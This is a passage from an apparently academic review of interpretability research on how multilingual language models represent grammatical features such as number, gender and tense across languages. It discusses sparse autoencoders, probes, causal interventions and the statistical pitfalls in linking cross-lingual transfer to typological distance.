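If the probes depend on shared features, deleting those features should lower the probes' accuracy. Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was among the top 32 for at least two languages. When they deleted all multilingual features from Llama 3, average probe accuracy dropped to 61 percent, which they describe as close to chance. Deleting only the quarter with the widest and strongest influence across languages lowered accuracy to 64 percent, so most of the effect came from a small group of features.

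The large drop is unsurprising, because the features were selected for their influence on these same probes. The comparison with features that were influential in only one language is more informative, and deleting those caused a smaller drop. But a feature counted as multilingual if it reached the top 32 in at least one other language, which strong features are more likely to do than weak ones. The experiment would have been more convincing if the two groups had matched in number of features and average strength.

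Even a perfectly matched comparison would show only which features the probe depends on, because the probe reads layer 16 right after features are deleted there, before the model does any further computation. Probes trained separately on different languages rely on many of the same directions, which supports shared encoding, but the results do not test whether Llama 3 uses those directions when it generates text.

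### Changing the tense of a translation

A translation test comes closer to answering that question. Brinkmann and colleagues had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they altered a single feature for tense, number or gender. (Turkish has no grammatical gender, so they left it out of the gender tests.) Altering the tense feature, for example, should turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. They picked one multilingual feature per category by inspecting which words activated it, and set its activation to a multiple of its highest value in a large sample of text. They made this change only at the last position at each step of the translation.

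With 64 examples in each setting, one feature was often enough to change the translation as intended, though for some categories it often was not. Side effects on the other categories were rare. This is the study's best evidence that the model can use a shared representation in its output, because the effect had to pass through the rest of the network to reach the text and the same feature worked for more than one language.

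The interventions often raised activations above any that occur naturally, so they show what a feature can do when it is forced up, but a model might rarely rely on that feature in ordinary use. The best multiple also differed between categories and languages, and some interventions produced nonsense, such as endless repetition. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the results by feeding the translations back into the unaltered model and checking whether the probe's label had changed. A garbled translation could also change that label, although it would probably disturb the other probes too. Some features with a strong effect on the probe had little effect on the text the model produced.

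Removing a feature is a better test of what a model normally uses. Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for number in English, mainly with Pythia-70M, a very small decoder model. After *the men in the park*, the model should continue with *are*, not *is*. When they removed features for "plural" from the vector of *men*, the model produced singular verbs. Removing features for "singular" had less effect. They conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the absence of that mark. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Pythia-70M also had features on plural nouns that made no difference to the verb, so even a feature that reliably indicates a plural may be irrelevant to agreement.

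Gender may be less orderly. In German, *der* ("the") is masculine in the nominative but feminine in the dative. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) learned changes to a model's weights that replace one article with another for a single combination of gender and case. Their training also included examples of other combinations, where the article was supposed to stay the same. If the model chose articles by abstract rules, a change for one combination should not affect unrelated ones, but it often did. Drechsel and colleagues infer that models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts. This does not rule out a shared gender feature, but finding one would not prove that the model uses it to choose articles.

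### Features that belong to one language

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to look for language-specific features. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by their average activation in one language minus their average in nine others. In Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, most languages had one feature that stood out. Deleting a language's top two features made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on others. These features also responded to context. A French noun activated the main Spanish feature more strongly after Spanish words than on its own.

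Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, using 15 languages. The other features are not necessarily shared between languages, because a feature counted as language-specific only if it was active in more than 10 percent of the word pieces and at least 98 percent of the texts in its language. A feature for the Hindi ergative marker, for instance, would probably be too rare to qualify.

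The location of these features helps reconcile the two lines of research. Andrylie and colleagues found most of them in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only the middle layer, where shared features should be relatively easy to find. A model could represent "plural" similarly across many languages in its middle layers, then choose the right ending for each language in later layers.

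But the middle layers also encode which language a sentence is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the word vectors of parallel sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, at least 98 percent of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. This is compatible with a shared feature for number, because a vector can encode the language in some directions and number in others. Houghton and colleagues found that word class in English accounts for only a few percent of the variation between vectors, yet a probe can still identify it easily.

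Script is a more serious obstacle. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) took text in non-Latin scripts and rewrote it in the Latin alphabet. The neurons and sparse features associated with Hindi in its usual script were almost entirely different from those associated with romanised Hindi. The features for romanised text did not match those for English either. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect. The separation between scripts persisted in Llama-3-8B, although the larger models could translate romanised text reasonably well. Verma and colleagues had selected these neurons and features because they distinguish languages, so features for number or gender could behave differently. Extending Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment to romanised Hindi could test directly whether the gender feature responds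 to it as well.

### Whether the features are real

Features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features recurred. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than those that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. Brinkmann and colleagues used a variant with such a penalty, so their features may be more reproducible than the 30 percent figure suggests.

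For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other runs. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing vectors and preserving the model's predictions. Their automatic descriptions more often mentioned phrases and syntactic roles, whereas unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Shared grammatical features are thus more likely to be among the stable ones, though a second run might split the gender feature in two or merge it with another. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features together covered much the same subspace in every run, which supports studying whole subspaces, as in experiments that swap them between languages.

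A stable feature may still not correspond to anything in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial vectors built from known features. Three of them accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the vectors but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The paper also tested autoencoders trained on real models with some of the autoencoders' parts kept at or near their random starting values. These did about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to a model's knowledge. The tests included layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the layer that Brinkmann and colleagues studied.

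These results weaken the claim that Llama 3 has a distinct unit for gender, because a direction can look meaningful and change the output when edited even if training did little to choose it. The claim that languages share directions is less vulnerable. If even a random direction influenced the number probes for both French and Hindi, the two languages' vectors would still have something in common. Researchers could measure how much of the overlap depends on learned features by repeating the comparison with Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders.

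Researchers could also repeat the experiment on an untrained Llama. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores of how understandable a model's features are do not separate trained models from random ones. A sensible description of a feature is therefore weak evidence of what the model has learned. The most informative comparison would be between languages in different scripts, which share few word pieces.

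## Swapping grammatical information between languages to test its use

When Brinkmann and colleagues changed the tense of a translation, they often pushed a feature beyond its natural range. A gentler causal intervention uses only values that the model has computed itself. Researchers run the model on two sentences that differ in one grammatical property, copy a small part of a vector from one run into the other, and measure the effect on the predicted next word. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in fifteen languages to test whether the part of the vector that controls a construction in one language also controls it in others.

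### Learning which direction to swap

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ only in the property of interest. *The man near the cabinet* calls for the verb *is*, and *The men near the cabinet* calls for *are*. To make the model treat the singular sentence as plural, researchers take these steps:

1. They run the model on *The men near the cabinet* (the source) and save its vector **s** at one layer and one position, such as *near*.
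2. They run the model on *The man near the cabinet* (the base) as far as the same layer and position, where the vector is **b**.
3. They replace the base's value along one direction, **a**, with the source's value, and leave the rest of **b** as it was.
4. They let the remaining layers run on the altered vector and record the probabilities of *is* and *are*.
5. They adjust **a** to make *are* more probable, and repeat the procedure with other pairs.

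The altered vector in step 3 is

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{s} \cdot \mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{a}$$

where **a** has length 1, so that **s** · **a** and **b** · **a** are the values of the two vectors along it. For example, suppose the vectors have only two numbers, with **a** = (0.6, 0.8), **b** = (2, 1) and **s** = (2, −4). The base's value along **a** is 2 and the source's is −2. The formula subtracts 4 times **a** from **b**, which gives (−0.4, −2.2). This vector has the plural sentence's value along **a**, but at right angles to **a** it still has the singular sentence's value of 1.

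Training changes only **a**, not the model. DAS learns the direction that best changes the model's output, whereas a linear probe learns the one that best predicts a label. Both sentences contain the word *near*, so **b** and **s** differ there only because the attention layers have brought in information from *man* or *men*.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed DAS because earlier methods swapped whole neurons. Their example is a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both inputs are true. Each of its two neurons mixes both inputs, so swapping the neuron that mostly reflects the first input can give the wrong answer. Rotating the vector of the two neurons' values by 20 degrees before swapping always gives the right answer. DAS finds such rotations by training instead of trying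 every possibility.

### Measuring the effect

The usual measure of success is the log odds-ratio from Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*. If *p* is a probability before the swap and *p′* the probability after it, then

$$\text{odds} = \log\left(\frac{p(\textit{is})}{p(\textit{are})} \times \frac{p'(\textit{are})}{p'(\textit{is})}\right)$$

A swap with no effect scores 0. If *is* was 20 times as probable as *are* before the swap, and *are* is 5 times as probable as *is* afterwards, the score is log 100, or about 4.6. A score can be high even when the same word remains more probable. If *is* went from being 100 times as probable as *are* to only twice as probable, the score would still be log 50, or about 3.9.

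DAS can also succeed too easily. Arora and colleagues tested it on 29 English tasks in the Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS directions scored 10.7 on average and linear probe directions scored 3.7. They then adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the correct next words with arbitrary ones, such as *dog* for *he* and *give* for *she*. DAS could learn these pairings too. With the scores on arbitrary words subtracted, DAS scored 3.3 and the probes scored 4.2. DAS even found effects in an untrained model. A strong effect in the language used to learn the direction is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses it. Transfer to another language is a harder test, because the direction isn't trained to work there.

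### Fifteen languages and three constructions

Boguraev and colleagues tested four decoder models with about 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. Two of them, mGPT and Tiny Aya, were designed to be multilingual. The others were the two smallest text models of Llama 3.2, which can handle many languages although multilingual use was not their main purpose. These are the English versions of the sentences:

| Construction | Languages | Minimal pair | Next word |
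|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | *The man / The men near the cabinet* | *is / are* |
| Pronoun gender | 13 | *James / Mary lied because* | *he / she* |
| Object extraction | 7 | *I know that / what she saw* | *the* / full stop |

In *I know that she saw*, the verb *saw* still needs an object, so a word such as *the* is likely to come next. In *I know what she saw*, *what* is already the object, so the sentence can end. Linguists call *what* the filler and the empty position after *saw* the gap.

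To test transfer, Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from English pairs and applied it unchanged to Italian ones. The base might be *L'uomo vicino alla tavola* ("the man near the table") and the source *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola* ("the men near the table"). Both swapped vectors come from the Italian sentences, and only the direction comes from English. If the model encodes number along the same direction in both languages, the swap should make *sono* ("are") more likely and *è* ("is") less likely.

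They learned a separate direction for every layer and for three positions in each construction, using up to 400 pairs that the model already handled correctly, and tested each direction on 100 new pairs. The models' accuracy on the task itself was at least 90 percent in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. It was below 80 percent in only one, the smallest Llama model on Bulgarian number agreement.

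Twelve of the fifteen languages are Indo-European, which limits the sample's diversity. The number test uses all twelve, and the object test uses seven of them. The other three, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, appear only in the test of pronoun gender.

### Transfer compared with the controls

Boguraev and colleagues used two main controls. The first measured the effect on unrelated words, such as *dog* and *give*, in the same sentences. A number direction, for example, should not make *give* more likely after *The man near the cabinet*. The second applied each direction to a different construction, such as a number direction to *James lied because*.

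Transfer to other languages was significantly stronger than both controls for every model, construction and position. Swaps worked best at the first words of the sentence in early layers, and at words closer to the prediction in later layers. The model apparently carries the information forward from the noun to the position where it uses it. These effects are changes in the model's own predictions, unlike the probe results.

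Boguraev and colleagues used a weaker control with unrelated words than *CausalGym* did. *CausalGym* trained new directions on the arbitrary words, which shows how much DAS can achieve without relying on grammar. Boguraev and colleagues only checked whether directions trained on real words also affected arbitrary ones. Repeating their experiment on untrained copies of the four models would show whether transfer depends on what the models have learned.

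Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that DAS results in English could change considerably when the test sentences used entirely different vocabulary, which suggests that the learned directions can fit particular words. Boguraev and colleagues therefore added a third control, in which they tested their directions on new grammatical continuations. For number, they measured *has* and *have* instead of *is* and *are*. Transfer between languages again exceeded both other controls in all models and positions.

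The new continuations were less successful for object extraction. Transfer was always stronger than the effect on unrelated words, but the difference was significant in only four of twelve comparisons. The change in continuations was also small in most languages. In English, *a* replaced *the* and a comma replaced the full stop. Boguraev and colleagues point out that this test had the fewest languages. They also divided each transfer score by the score within the original language, which was much higher for object extraction than for the other constructions. They regard the resulting low ratios as artificial, but the ratios could also mean that the languages share a smaller part of this mechanism. Pronoun gender had no suitable alternative words to test.

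### Language families and typological distance

If related languages shared mechanisms that others lacked, a direction learned in Italian should work much better in French than in Russian. The evidence was mixed. In 13 of 36 comparisons, none of them for object extraction, transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer to all languages.

Boguraev and colleagues also grouped languages by their patterns of transfer and measured how well the groups matched language families. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when languages lie close to their own family and far from others, and negative when they lie closer to another family. For number and gender, no score exceeded 0.24 and some were well below zero. One score for object extraction reached 0.54, but most were much lower.

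Typological distance predicted transfer better. Boguraev and colleagues took it from lang2vec, a database that represents each language as a list of grammatical properties, and used a regression that allowed for differences between models and between languages. Transfer fell with distance at all nine positions, with the log odds-ratio dropping by 0.32 to 1.04 for each standard deviation of distance. Model size had no significant effect of its own, although distance mattered slightly more in larger models at three positions. Typologically distant languages also tend to differ in other ways, such as vocabulary, so the regression cannot show that grammatical differences caused the decline.

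Some languages were hubs, meaning that learned directions transferred well both from and to them. Most hubs were typologically close to the rest of the sample, with correlations from 0.59 for number to 0.85 for gender. In this sample, those are mainly typical European languages. The amount of training text was a weaker predictor in mGPT, the only model with open training data, with correlations of about 0.2 for number and object extraction and 0.72 for gender. Each correlation is based on at most 13 languages.

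### Could the directions only reflect translation?

The test sentences are close translations of each other, so similar word meanings could explain transfer here, as they could for probes. If a model places *men* close to Italian *uomini*, a direction that separates *man* from *men* would also separate *uomo* from *uomini*, even without a shared representation of grammatical number.

Boguraev and colleagues give two arguments against this explanation. One is the test with new continuations. A direction that merely matched *are* with its Italian translation *sono* would probably not affect *has* and *have* as well, so the test is good evidence that the directions are not tied to particular verbs. However, the nouns came from the same templates as before, so the directions could still be tied to the nouns.

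Boguraev and colleagues' other argument is that translation alone should work equally well between any two languages, whereas transfer fell as typological distance increased. This is less convincing because, as they show themselves, similar languages also tend to share more cognates and word pieces, and a model may match words between such languages more easily.

Transfer could also come from shared meaning, without a word-for-word match. *Men* and *uomini* both refer to more than one person, and a model could use a general direction for "more than one" to choose the verb form. Testing nouns whose grammatical number differs from that of their translation would separate meaning from grammar. For example, English *hair* takes a singular verb, while Italian *capelli* takes a plural one.

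### One attention head for English and Spanish

Earlier work on number agreement found a shared direction without DAS. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) searched Gemma 2B, a decoder model from Google, for its agreement circuit, the set of components that together produce the correct verb. They used activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output with its output for another sentence and requires no training.

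The same attention head had the largest effect in both English and Spanish. An attention head is one of several units in a layer that move information between positions. This head's output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. In the same layer, a single neuron responded to this signal. It promoted verbs such as *are* and *were* when its activation was positive, and *is* and *has* when it was negative.

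Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The most likely words other than verbs hardly changed. They found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, though in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects.

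Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this direction by looking for the main source of variation in the head's output, so their result avoids the objection that DAS can force an effect. However, they chose how strongly to push the output along the direction, while DAS uses values from real sentences. The two methods have different weaknesses, but both indicate that English number directions can control verbs in another language. Ferrando and Costa-jussà tested only one other language and one family of models.

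### The same heads in 29 languages

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared many more languages, using six models from five families. Their prompts resembled entries in a grammar book, such as "Conjugation of the verb *speak* in present tense: he", which the model should complete with *speaks*. They copied each attention head's output from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another and measured how far this restored the first prompt's verb form. This gave them a map of the important heads for each language, and they correlated the maps of different languages within the same model.

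Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. It was lowest for changing "they" to "we" (0.50) and highest for changing "I" to singular "you" (0.69). Heads that were important in two languages also divided their attention among the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and the rest of the prompt in very similar ways.

Verbs in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not change with the subject. Gidi and colleagues used a broader measure that they could apply to every language, and found that the maps of these four resembled those of the other languages much less. Three of the four are Germanic, like German and Icelandic, so the division does not follow language families. English was in between. In all six models, its maps became more like those of languages with richer conjugation when the prompt required a form such as *speaks*.

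Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads when languages require the same grammatical operation. But part of the difference may come from the measure. In Swedish, "I speak" and "he speaks" have the same verb form, so copying a head's output cannot restore a contrast between them. The remaining effects may be small and irregular, which would lower the correlation with any other language. The same applies to English prompts where the verb form does not change.

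Gidi and colleagues also did not apply anything from one language to another. Their maps show where agreement happens in 29 languages, but a model could use the same head for two languages and still encode number along different directions in its output. The experiments of Boguraev and colleagues and of Ferrando and Costa-jussà test whether languages share a direction.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

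In English, a determiner agrees with its noun (*these dogs*), a verb with its subject (*the dogs bark*), and a reflexive pronoun with the noun it refers to (*the girl saw herself*). Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement neurons between languages and also asked whether these kinds of agreement rely on the same neurons within a language. In each of seven models, they selected the top 1 percent of neurons separately for each of 67 English constructions.

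Different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their selected neurons on average. The overlap between agreement and other constructions was only 6 to 8 percent. No neuron was selected for all 67 constructions, so the models do not seem to have neurons for grammar in general. In Russian and Chinese, several kinds of agreement again formed some of the most coherent groups.

Some of the overlap may reflect a response to odd sentences rather than to agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others that changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The neurons that responded to these changes had a 13 percent overlap with the agreement neurons, not far below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement.

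These results are compatible with those of Boguraev and colleagues, whose number directions had little effect on pronoun gender. The same set of neurons can encode number along one direction and gender along another, so shared neurons do not imply a single signal for all agreement.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested use more narrowly than they compared overlap. They set to zero the neurons they had identified for a construction, then tested the model on that same construction. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma 3 4B. They did not test whether the neurons shared by two kinds of agreement were important for both, and they describe their analyses as mainly correlational. Across 57 languages, they found that languages with more similar syntax shared more neurons for number agreement. This matches the effect of typological distance on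 DAS directions, although both studies measured similarity with lang2vec.

### Subjects and objects as such

Most of these findings concern agreement, which is only one consequence of being a subject. Swapping the number of *man* and *men* changes the verb form but not which noun the model treats as the subject. In Boguraev and colleagues' sentences, the subject is always the first noun, so a model could succeed by copying that noun's number, without any general category of subject. A model that followed only the nearest noun, *cabinet*, would fail. Pronoun gender has even less to do with grammatical relations. The Chinese sentences use titles equivalent to *Mr* and *Mrs*, so the direction may only separate men from women.

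Object extraction comes closer, because the swap changes whether the model predicts an object after the verb. The direction might only encode that the clause began with *what* instead of *that*, but results from English make this less likely. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, found that DAS directions transferred between seven constructions with a missing object, including *It was the boy that the man liked*, which contains no question word. Transfer to subject–verb agreement was much weaker. Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching and found that a few attention heads were important in all seven constructions, and the result held with new vocabulary. So English models seem to have a fairly general way of tracking a missing object, but the evidence that other languages share it comes from six Indo-European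 languages and is weaker for new continuations.

The most direct test of whether a model uses information about subjects gave mixed results. GPT-2 has four attention heads that tend to attend from a verb to its subject. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced these heads to attend to a different noun, such as *window* in *The woman by the window is*. They then measured whether the model preferred a next word that suits the true subject, such as *amused*, or one that suits the other noun, such as *dusty*. A score of 1 means the preference matches that for a sentence with only the true subject, and 0 means it matches that for a sentence with only the other noun. Redirecting the heads lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the true subject as the subject.

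On this measure, the effect was not reliably larger than the effect of redirecting four random heads. The difference was small but significant on a measure based on the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject may also be available elsewhere in the network. They tested only the smallest GPT-2 model on 48 English sentences with one structure, and they note that such heads may be more important in languages with freer word order and more case endings.

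None of these experiments swaps the roles of subject and object, but German has suitable minimal pairs for doing so. *Der Mann sieht* ("the man sees") leads the model to predict an object, such as one that begins with *den*. In *Den Mann sieht*, the man is the one seen, and the sentence still needs a subject, such as one that begins with *der*. Researchers could use DAS to learn a direction that changes one prediction into the other, then apply it to Russian or Czech, which also mark these roles with endings and allow either order.

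## Whether transfer between languages measures grammatical similarity

In the intervention experiments, directions for number and gender transferred less well between languages with less similar grammars. Probing studies often find the same pattern, and some researchers conclude that the model has encoded how similar the grammars are. The correlation alone does not establish this, because a probe can also transfer badly if it worked badly in the language it was trained on.

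### Distances between clouds of relation vectors

Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, measured similarity without transferring a probe. (The same first author later led the study of prototypes.) They used 24 languages and represented each grammatical relation by the head's mBERT vector minus the dependent's. Each treebank becomes a cloud of labelled points. To compare two languages, they calculated how much work it takes to turn one cloud into the other, which mathematicians call an optimal transport distance. Moving a point **x** with label *y* onto a point **x**′ with label *y*′ costs

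$$\sqrt{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}' \rVert^2 + W(y, y')^2}$$

where $W(y, y')$ is the transport distance between all the points labelled *y* in one language and all those labelled *y*′ in the other. The distance between the languages is the lowest average cost of any plan that moves the whole of one cloud onto the other. An English subject link is cheap to match with a Spanish one if the two points are close and if English subject links in general lie near Spanish ones. The calculation ignores the names of the labels and uses only the positions of the points that share one.

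Xu and colleagues compared the results with a measure from formal linguistics, which describes each language by yes-or-no settings of abstract grammatical parameters. The measure was available for 19 of the 24 languages, and its rank correlation with the distances from mBERT's layer 7 was 0.80.

However, the correlation was already 0.72 for mBERT's input layer and 0.68 for a copy that kept the trained word-piece vectors but had random layers. Most of the agreement therefore doesn't depend on what mBERT's layers have learned. Some of it may come from word pieces that related languages share. The treebanks also differ in how often each relation occurs. Finnish has fewer adpositions than English, so any plan must move some English adposition links onto other Finnish relations, whatever the model has learned.

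The distances from layer 7 also predicted how much accuracy a parser would lose between two languages better than either baseline did. They matched the formal measure less closely for languages that mBERT represents poorly, where a linear classifier was also less accurate at identifying relations. Its accuracy ranged from 92.5 percent in Portuguese to 70.8 percent in Vietnamese. If a model represents some languages worse than others, the distance between two languages can reflect the quality of their vectors as well as their grammar.

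### Typological distance as a predictor

Other researchers infer similarity from transfer itself. Mysiak and Cyranka (2023), in *Is German secretly a Slavic language?*, trained structural probes for mBERT on eleven languages and tested them on eight Slavic ones. On average, the five Slavic training languages did best, German came next and Finnish was last. With an untrained copy of mBERT, tested only on Polish, French and Spanish were instead the best training languages after Polish itself.

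Mysiak and Cyranka conclude that mBERT learns about language groups, and they connect German's rank to a proposal that Germanic and Slavic word order have a common origin. The results from the untrained copy support the first conclusion, but the second depends on small differences. German's average lead over English was 2.2 points, and German was even a better training language than Belarusian for Czech, Slovak and Slovene. The scores of probes tested on their own training language also differed by more than four points, possibly because the treebanks vary in quality.

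A numerical measure of typological distance allows a more systematic test, but the distance depends on several choices in how it is calculated. The usual source, lang2vec, has many gaps. In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) could compare only 63 percent of its syntactic properties for an average pair of languages. They also found that its ready-made distances wrongly give the maximum value for some languages. Their similarity scores from lang2vec correlated at just 0.61 with scores from Grambank, another database of grammatical properties.

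Blaschke and colleagues ran experiments covering 263 languages. Syntactic similarity best predicted transfer for word classes and parsing, but for a topic classifier that used letter sequences, the best predictor was overlap in three-letter sequences. They compared the scores of different taggers on the same test language, so that differences in test set difficulty would not be mistaken for effects of similarity.

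Grammatical distance is also hard to separate from other kinds of distance. *Probing Multilingual BERT for Genetic and Typological Signals* (2020) found that mBERT's distances between languages correlated most with family relationship and geography, and warned that these distances might combine several factors.

### Agreement probes in seventeen languages

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) asks whether such a correlation could come from the probes. The experiment uses XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual decoder model, and sentence pairs from *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, a benchmark by Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues with 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. The two sentences in each pair differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject, as in *The boys walk* and *The boys walks*.

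Jumelet and colleagues made the pairs automatically by changing a word's form in UD sentences. They first checked how consistently subjects and verbs agree in each language's treebank, to avoid marking correct sentences as errors. In Dutch, about 99 percent of plural subjects had a plural verb. In Turkish, only 16 percent of plural subjects before the verb had one, because the plural ending on the verb is optional. They dropped such cases, so the benchmark does not test exactly the same kinds of agreement in every language.

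For each of seventeen languages, Rahbar trained a linear probe to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the verb's vector in the model's middle layer. Each probe learned from at most 180 pairs. Rahbar then applied every probe to the other sixteen languages, for a total of 272 ordered pairs of languages. Rahbar took the distances between languages from lang2vec's syntactic properties, by which English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

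Transfer accuracy fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.66. But the probes also did worse in their own language the further that language was from the rest of the sample, with a correlation of −0.74. These are the five most distant languages:

| Language | Average distance to the other sixteen | Probe accuracy in its own language (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.397 | 49.3 |
| Basque | 0.310 | 75.5 |
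| Urdu | 0.307 | 43.3 |
| Hindi | 0.302 | 37.5 |
| Arabic | 0.302 | 49.7 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so four of these five probes had learned nothing useful about their own language. A probe that fails in Turkish will probably fail in English too, even if the model encodes agreement the same way in both. Of the 272 transfer scores, 64 come from the four failed probes, and another 52 come from working probes applied to those four languages.

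Control tasks, which test for memorisation, would not reveal this problem. Comparing languages also requires the probes to be about equally reliable in each.

Rahbar does not know why the four probes failed. The amount of training data for the probes is unlikely to be the reason, because sixteen languages had 180 pairs and Basque's probe worked with only 163. XGLM may have been trained on too little text in the four languages. Jumelet and colleagues found that language models generally handle agreement better in languages with more text on the web. XGLM may also split the four languages' verbs into unhelpful pieces or encode agreement differently in these languages, or agreement may be easier to read at another layer.

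Word order could also contribute. MultiBLiMP includes sentences with the verb before its subject, an order that Arabic allows. A decoder model has not yet processed the subject when it reaches such a verb, so no probe could determine from the verb's vector whether the two agree.

Hindi's score is suspicious because it is 2.7 standard errors below chance. Rahbar suggests that the labels may be reversed or the probe may be reading the wrong word. However, leaving out only Hindi hardly changes the correlations.

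### Why dropping the failed probes does not settle it

Without the four languages, 156 pairs remain, and the correlation between transfer and distance weakens from −0.66 to −0.47. The share of variation that distance accounts for falls from 43 to 22 percent. Excluding these languages also removes most of the largest distances, so this decline does not show that failed probes produced half of the effect.

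A narrower range of distances weakens a correlation even if every probe works perfectly. Suppose that transfer falls along a straight line with slope *β*, that the distances have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$, and that the scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\beta\sigma_d}{\sqrt{\beta^2\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

If the slope and the scatter stay the same, reducing the spread of distances by 39 percent is enough to weaken the correlation from −0.66 to −0.47. The weaker correlation could therefore come from removing bad probes, distant languages, or both.

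Rahbar tried to separate the two causes by recalculating the correlation for all 2,380 ways of dropping four languages. Only two other choices weakened the correlation more than dropping the four failures did. This is weaker evidence against the probes than the ranking suggests, because most of the other choices remove languages near the centre of the sample and leave the range of distances intact.

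Only three other choices remove languages that are at least as distant in total. Judging by the distances in the table, these must be the ones that drop Basque and keep Urdu, Hindi or Arabic. They gave correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. Removing a working probe instead of a failed one made little difference in two cases and weakened the correlation further in the third. This suggests that the range of distances matters a good deal, but each choice still removes three failed probes.

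A clean comparison would drop four equally distant languages whose probes work, but the sample has no such set, so Rahbar does not estimate how much of the correlation comes from the probes. With only thirteen languages remaining, the size of the correlation is also very uncertain. Resampling languages gives a 95 percent interval from −0.77 to +0.18, although the association is still significant in a permutation test (p = 0.025). A better sample would add distant languages with working probes and central languages with poor ones.

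Other studies have partly accounted for probe quality. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) found that classifiers with higher scores in their training language transferred better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.86 in four models. The paper adjusted for that score before testing whether similarity between languages predicted transfer. This adjustment is useful, but it becomes imprecise when the score and the distance between languages are as closely related as in Rahbar's data.

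### Counting languages instead of pairs

The 272 pairs come from only seventeen languages, so each language appears in 32 of them. If the model's vectors for Turkish are unusually easy to disturb, for instance, that will affect all sixteen experiments on Turkish sentences. Those experiments also tend to involve large distances, because Turkish is far from the other languages. One peculiarity of Turkish could therefore produce sixteen results that look like separate evidence for an effect of distance.

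A significance test has to preserve this dependence. A simple permutation test shuffles the 272 distances among the pairs, which breaks up the results for Turkish and makes large chance correlations look rarer than they are. The Mantel test shuffles the names of the languages instead. Swapping the names Turkish and French, for example, moves all of Turkish's distances together. Rahbar repeated this shuffling 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled correlation was at least as strong as the real one.

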